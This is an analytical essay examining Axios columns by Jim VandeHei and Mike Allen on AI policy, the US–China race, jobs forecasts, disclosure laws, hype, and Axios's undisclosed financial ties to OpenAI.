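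Companies do sometimes hold back. In April 2026, although no regulator had told it to, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to just over 40 organizations because the model was so good at finding security holes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities within weeks, so one company's caution can give people only a little time to fix their software.

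China makes an agreement harder because American law can't bind Chinese labs. In January 2025, three days before he left office as President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan called VandeHei and Allen with what they described as a "catastrophic" warning. Axios' *A chilling, "catastrophic" warning* also draws on their background conversations with other Biden officials. They wrote that these officials privately treated beating China as the only thing that mattered.

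Sullivan himself said he wasn't an AI doomer, and he wanted Trump to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on global rules for AI, much as countries had done with nuclear weapons. VandeHei and Allen predicted that the race would have no single winner, because other countries would soon match each advance. If they're right, a lead is worth less, and there is less reason to take big risks to get one. The best reply is that a lead of even a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

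Vice President JD Vance has made the bluntest case against stopping. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could step in if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and could then dominate America with its AI.

Amodei wants to slow China down instead. At the September 2025 summit, he told VandeHei that letting American companies sell chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios, 2025). That position fits his warnings about AI if a bigger lead over China would let American labs be more careful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, says export restrictions haven't slowed Chinese AI.

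### When did "Washington does nothing" stop being true?

On May 30, 2025, two days after the white-collar bloodbath column, VandeHei told Joe Scarborough on MSNBC's "Morning Joe" that AI would "reorder society". According to TheWrap's *Axios CEO Warns AI Will ‘Reorder Society’*, he said it felt like living in a simulation, because he could see where the world was going while Washington paid so little attention. "What we're saying is: just pay attention," he said. He also called AI a "massive opportunity" and said upheaval was avoidable.

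The columns that June were harsher. *The scariest AI reality* describes Washington as "doing nothing to slow or police" the companies. In a June 25 column calling for an AI version of the Marshall Plan, VandeHei and Allen wrote that most of America and Congress "shrugs" (Axios, 2025).

This was close to the truth on safety rules. Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and companies shared information about their models with the government voluntarily. Washington was more active in trying to block state and local AI rules. The House had passed a ten-year ban on them as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to put similar language in the annual defense bill and failed again.

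In December, Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) described a government working hard to speed up AI through contracts, partial tariff relief and deals in the Middle East. VandeHei and Allen also included Steve Bannon's view that this alliance with technology billionaires would cost Trump his working-class supporters. They reported that a leaked order to withhold federal funds from states that regulated AI was back under consideration. Days later, Trump signed an order that threatened some of the states' broadband money and told the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws.

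The public had never really been indifferent to AI. Pew asked Americans about it every year from 2023 to 2025, and each time roughly half felt more concern than excitement. In a February 2026 column (Axios, 2026), VandeHei and Allen cited a poll in which 77 percent worried that AI could threaten humanity, but they noted that AI still wasn't a top issue in the midterm campaigns.

### The disclosure rules they left out

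In April 2026, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the federal government required "zero transparency" from AI companies. Axios' *We've been warned* also makes the wider claim that there were "no meaningful requirements" to disclose how companies train their models. VandeHei and Allen cited a Stanford index of how much AI companies disclose, which had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

The wider claim leaves out laws already in force. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies releasing new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers to post a summary of the data they used, and a separate California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

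VandeHei and Allen should have told readers that the laws existed. They could defend their claim by pointing to the word "meaningful," since a summary reveals little about how a company trained a model, and the EU couldn't fine anyone under its rules for these models until August 2026.

VandeHei was less precise on television. In a Grabien clip titled *Jim Vandehei*, he repeated the point about transparency and said AI was "wiping out entire sectors like the software industry", citing a $2 trillion fall in value. That was a fall in share prices, which reflect what investors expect, and the software companies still existed.

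### From testing agreements to the midterms

The shift in Washington came weeks after the April column. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, a May 2026 news report, attributes it to models like Mythos that could find security flaws extremely fast. The White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, though some officials wanted the government to have early access without the power to block a release. The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

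Trump signed an AI order on June 2. According to the *Hoover Daily Report* (2026), Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution wrote that the administration was trying to strike a careful balance and gain "visibility". A week later, Axios (2026) reported that the White House was still negotiating a federal law to override state AI laws, now combined with protections for children and measures against deepfakes.

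From May or June 2026, Washington was taking some action on AI, but it was still fair to say that it required very little. VandeHei and Allen made this distinction in September, when they wrote that the companies faced "no required oversight".

Coxon's resignation that month brought Congress into the argument. In Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen reported alarm from both parties within about a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were racing blindly to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had led the effort to block state AI laws, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails.

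Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, wrote on September 14 that Trump, by contrast, had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the leaders of the main AI companies, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Its text says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves.

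Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying its job was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

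Two days before the November midterms, VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios' *OpenAI's post-election power play* that OpenAI was preparing for a less friendly Washington. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, promised proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI also planned to start calling data centers "AI compute campuses".

In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) called the elections the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In their Axios column before the vote, VandeHei and Allen had written that Democrats were eager to increase scrutiny and regulatory pressure on the industry, and that the technology leaders closest to Trump would be their top targets.

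### Is Washington ready now?

After the elections, the columns focused more on Washington's lack of expertise. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that more than 50 leaders in government, business and technology all expected constant, disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. They described a government short of staff and AI expertise, and a Super Intelligence Force struggling to understand the risks. Nearly all of this came from unnamed sources, though readers could check that Trump had just replaced his national cyber director, a former Republican Party official, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. VandeHei and Allen themselves said she knew the subject better.

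Two days later, *When reality shouts* called AI's dangers "a *today* problem, if not a crisis" and cited the recent glitches at airports and banks as evidence. But the previous column had said that most of those glitches seemed to come from companies and agencies trying to secure their systems. The glitches show how urgent these repairs have become, but not that anyone has lost control of AI.

They also wrote that about two dozen researchers inside AI companies considered their AI too powerful and uncontrollable to release. Their colleague Madison Mills was more cautious in her report, published the same day in *Axios AM* (Allen, 2026). More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer thought the most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

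VandeHei and Allen asked Congress to make AI its only short-term priority, the government to put safety and cybersecurity first, and leaders to talk to the public about AI nearly every day. They said Trump's top cyber officials privately agreed that fast, bipartisan action was necessary. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any bill it passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

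## Are the columns hype, or too close to the AI companies?

Both charges have some merit. VandeHei and Allen have exaggerated how soon AI could do certain things, and they have often repeated AI executives' claims without checking them. They have also written about OpenAI without telling readers that OpenAI pays Axios. But nobody has shown that the money changed what they wrote, and they were closer to the truth about where AI was heading than their harshest critics.

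Access journalism is reporting that depends on closeness to powerful people and may go easy on them to keep that access. Critics accused VandeHei and Allen of this long before they wrote about AI. In 2018 Trump told the Axios reporter Jonathan Swan on camera that he might end birthright citizenship by executive order. Trump wrongly added that no other country had birthright citizenship, and Swan didn't challenge him. The New Republic's *Axios is a distillation of political journalism’s worst instincts* accepts that Axios wasn't trading coverage for scoops, but argues that it cared more about the scoop than anything else, including whether Trump's plan was likely to happen.

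### The "super-agents" column

The clearest test of the AI columns is Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon*, published on January 19, 2025. VandeHei and Allen reported industry buzz that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce a breakthrough "in coming weeks" that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents". They thought the breakthrough could make AI "a true replacement for human workers". In one of their examples, someone asks an agent for new payment software, and the agent designs, tests and delivers it. They also reported that Altman would brief government officials behind closed doors on January 30.

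They attributed this to unnamed people in the US government and leading AI companies. Some of it sounds secondhand, such as the line that several OpenAI staff had been "telling friends" they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The briefing also wasn't a secret, since Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, had told its readers about it a week earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025).

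The column has plenty of caveats. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the AI world is full of hype, that investors have reason to exaggerate small advances, and that agents will flop if customers can't trust them. They quoted an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, complaining about "vague AI hype" on social media. But they set these doubts aside because their sources said this advance was "significant", and at least some of those sources worked for AI companies.

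The next day, Altman posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told people to cut their expectations by "100x". He was answering rumors that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. Altman didn't mention the column, and a company could release an impressive agent without having AGI, so his post wasn't quite a denial. He had also encouraged such hype himself. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, called the column "rather breathless" but noted that Altman had posted less than three weeks earlier about being "near the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

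Later that week OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It scored 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, according to Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin*. Anthropic's model had scored 14.9 percent the year before, so this was a big improvement, but Operator still failed most of the tasks. In early February OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. VandeHei and Allen had quoted an "AI insider" who was excited about AI's ability "to do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen", so at least one of their sources may have known about the product before its release.

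Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) confirmed that the briefing went ahead on January 30. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, came away unimpressed and wrote that other labs seemed to have already demonstrated the same technology.

OpenAI did release agents within weeks, but they clearly fell short of employees with doctorates. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tests new models, wrote that month that the agents he had tried were too fragile to be reliable for complicated tasks. His remark, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #100* (2025), was about products that predate Operator.

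The direction was right, though. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a model, GPT-6 Astra, that could update customer records, analyze scientific data, build a website and check that its features worked. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a different test from the one used for Operator. In November, Mollick judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found important gaps, but they were no longer caused by simple errors or hallucinations, the weakness VandeHei and Allen had worried about.

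AI still leaves a lot for people to do. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the leading models scored an average of 65 percent, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, but research is a fair test of anything called "Ph.D.-level". By that test, VandeHei and Allen's "true replacement" hadn't arrived 22 months after they said it might be weeks away.

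### False claims and unchecked claims

Critics of the columns often conflate three complaints: that VandeHei and Allen write false things, that they repeat claims nobody has checked, and that they have a financial reason to do so.

Outright falsehoods are fairly rare in the columns. The worst is probably presenting Amodei's odds of a civilization-scale disaster as odds of extinction. The sentence that annoyed critics most, on the possible loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, accurately reports what Amodei said.

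The complaint about unchecked claims is much stronger. Two days after the "bloodbath" column, Allison Morrow of CNN (2025) pointed out that Amodei had cited no research for his 50 percent figure. She compared him to a soda executive announcing that soda-making technology had become so good it would ruin the global economy.

Morrow also checked one of Amodei's scenarios herself. He had imagined the economy growing by 10 percent a year while a fifth of people had no job, so she asked Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist, whether both could happen at once. Sojourner said labor productivity would have to jump by about 30 percent, which he called "wildly unprecedented". If unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent, the number of people working falls by a sixth, so each remaining worker has to produce 32 percent more for total output to grow by 10 percent (1.10 divided by 0.833).

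That assumes it all happens in one year. Over five years, the longest period in Amodei's forecast, it comes to about 14 percent a year, still several times the 2 to 3 percent that Morrow gives for the computer boom of the 1980s and 1990s. VandeHei and Allen could have called an economist and then put this to Amodei.

Ed Zitron, a technology critic, was ruder, writing in *Sincerity Wins The War* that Axios "simply accepted that he said something and wrote it down". He proposed a good test for this kind of story, which is to find a company that has laid off, say, ten people and show exactly how AI now does their work. The layoffs listed in the "bloodbath" column don't pass it. VandeHei came closest when he claimed that half as many people now do twice the work on Axios's own technology team, but he didn't explain how he measured the work.

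Zitron also called Amodei's figure a "fib", but Amodei may believe his forecast even without data to support it. Zitron's own claims about AI have also held up poorly. He described what language models could do as "stuff we already do, done faster", and doubted that they could replace workers in almost any profession. He may still be right about replacing whole workers, but the models Mollick and Epoch tested in 2026 do far more than summarize messages.

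VandeHei and Allen's colleagues were more careful. In the same week as the "bloodbath" column, Axios's AI newsletter warned that employers who bet on AI and lost would have caused a "massive voluntary disruption" for nothing. A year later, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) accused the two labs of "trading in hype and doom" and making it nearly impossible to know what was coming. Morrow and Zitron had made much the same complaint about the interview with Amodei.

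### When is a company's warning evidence?

People usually trust a statement more if it hurts the person making it. An AI executive who warns that his product will put millions out of work seems to be making such a statement, since it invites regulation and public anger. VandeHei and Allen presented Amodei this way in the "bloodbath" column, saying he spoke out in the hope of "jarring" the government and his rivals into preparing.

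But the warning is also an advertisement, because a product that can replace half of a company's junior staff is worth a lot of money to that company. Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. Morrow noted that Amodei gave his warning days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude.

The more likely someone would be to give a warning even if it were false, the less the warning should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will soon destroy a great many jobs, and that an AI executive would warn about this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. The warning should then raise the reader's estimate to only 27 percent. If a false warning would harm the executive so much that he would give one only 10 percent of the time,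 the estimate should rise to 69 percent.

Amodei probably gave up little by issuing his warning. He did propose a tax on his own industry, but the proposal costs the industry nothing until Congress takes it up. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to deliver his warning, so it is stronger evidence of what he believes, though that doesn't make him right.

Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, had a blunter response to companies that warn about the technology they are building: "Then stop." He argued that if Amodei expects to do this much damage, he has a duty to avoid it or at least compensate for it. The companies usually answer that their rivals would carry on without them. That may be true, but it doesn't address compensation. Amodei's tax would require a law, but an AI company could set aside 3 percent of its revenue now without one.

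Motives are a poor guide to who is right, however, because critics can find one for any statement. In 2026 Altman said he was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Amodei, as Cal Newport described, began to talk about AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. Fortune (2026) left open whether Amodei had changed his mind or just found optimism more useful. If both the warning and the reassurance count as marketing, calling something marketing doesn't help predict what will happen to jobs. Peter McCrory works for Anthropic, but his evidence against a white-collar bloodbath is more useful than either man's opinion because he described a test that other economists can criticize.

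The best reason to listen to the labs is that they see new models first. In January 2025 OpenAI was still testing o3, its most advanced model, before release, and an executive, Brad Lightcap, said the company was already training the next one and expected "another big jump". So OpenAI staff who were "spooked" may have had a good reason that outsiders couldn't see. VandeHei and Allen's access to the labs is a real advantage, but mainly for judging what a model can do. The "bloodbath" forecast also depends on how thousands of employers will respond, and Amodei has no comparable view of that.

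Inside information can also mislead. OpenAI promoted o3 with its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The public later learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to much of it, including solutions. Epoch AI, which made the test, apologized for not disclosing the funding earlier and said its contract had prevented it from doing so. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, so the score may have been fair, but people needed to know about the funding to judge it.

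### Could seven big companies all be wrong?

In *Why you should be AI-obsessed*, published by Axios in September 2025, VandeHei and Allen answered readers who had asked why the two were so fixated on AI. They conceded that every AI company and investor has a "massive incentive" to hype, and that AI might never live up to its promise. But they argued that it could fall short only if the chief executives of America's seven biggest companies were "collectively delusional" about where they were spending trillions of dollars.

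This doesn't follow, because a company can make a sensible bet and lose without being delusional. Spending $200 billion on a one-in-four chance of making $1 trillion is a good bet on average, with $250 billion in expected revenue, but three times out of four the company loses the whole $200 billion. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind the others, in which case seven companies making the same bet are much weaker evidence than seven that decided independently.

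The list has its own problems. The column names only six companies. One is Nvidia, which sells the chips and profits from the others' spending even if they turn out to be wrong. Another is Meta, which lost tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, as Zitron often points out. Big announcements also aren't always backed by money. The Financial Times quoted people familiar with Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, who said OpenAI and its partners hadn't yet secured the funding when they announced it in January 2025.

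Companies that spend this much of their own cash on AI probably believe in it, which counts against the idea that the whole thing is a trick to impress investors. But they could earn the money back from advertising, cloud computing and coding tools without building a superintelligence or eliminating the country's office jobs.

VandeHei and Allen's other argument was their access. They wrote that they talk to White House officials, chief executives and AI experts "constantly", and that those with the most "insight, power and money" share their obsession. They also wrote that many companies' private budget talks were "heavy on jobs that won't exist in 18 months", which would mean by about March 2027. They named none of the companies, so nobody will be able to check. People who build AI, invest in it or have staked their companies on it are also likely to agree with one another, so their agreement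 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be.

### What did the columns disclose about Axios's money?

The super-agents column appeared four days after Axios and OpenAI announced their deal on local newsrooms. It discusses OpenAI at length but never mentions the deal. Tangermann, in *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, immediately noticed this and called VandeHei and Allen "hardly neutral observers". The AI-obsessed column doesn't mention the deal either, though it ends with advertisements for two new Axios newsletters about AI. These omissions fit Axios's general practice of mentioning the deal only in stories about media deals.

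It's hard to argue that the money created VandeHei's views. He said AI would "eviscerate" unprepared media companies nine months before the deal, and he has since rebuilt his own company around the technology. The Amodei interview came a year before Anthropic sponsored an Axios event. The columns have also criticized OpenAI, claiming that it doesn't understand its own models and that the government should rein it in.

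Still, almost every column assumes that AI is about to become enormously powerful, and OpenAI needs its customers and investors to believe this. A conflict of interest could also keep VandeHei and Allen from thinking to ask a question, and readers would have no way of noticing. One sentence of disclosure would have let readers take this into account, and it would have been easy for Axios to add.

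In a 2025 column, VandeHei defended Axios, mostly over its coverage of Trump. He wrote that Axios has no editorial page and would be "clinically and unemotionally" detached, like a doctor, on every topic "from Trump to AI", according to Mediaite's *Jim VandeHei Defends How Axios Is Covering Trump*. This is a strange description of columns that have "bloodbath" in the headline and tell readers to become obsessed and Congress what to do. He also asked readers to "just ask" rather than assume that Axios's decisions were corrupt. But readers of the super-agents column could have asked about a deal only if they already knew it existed.
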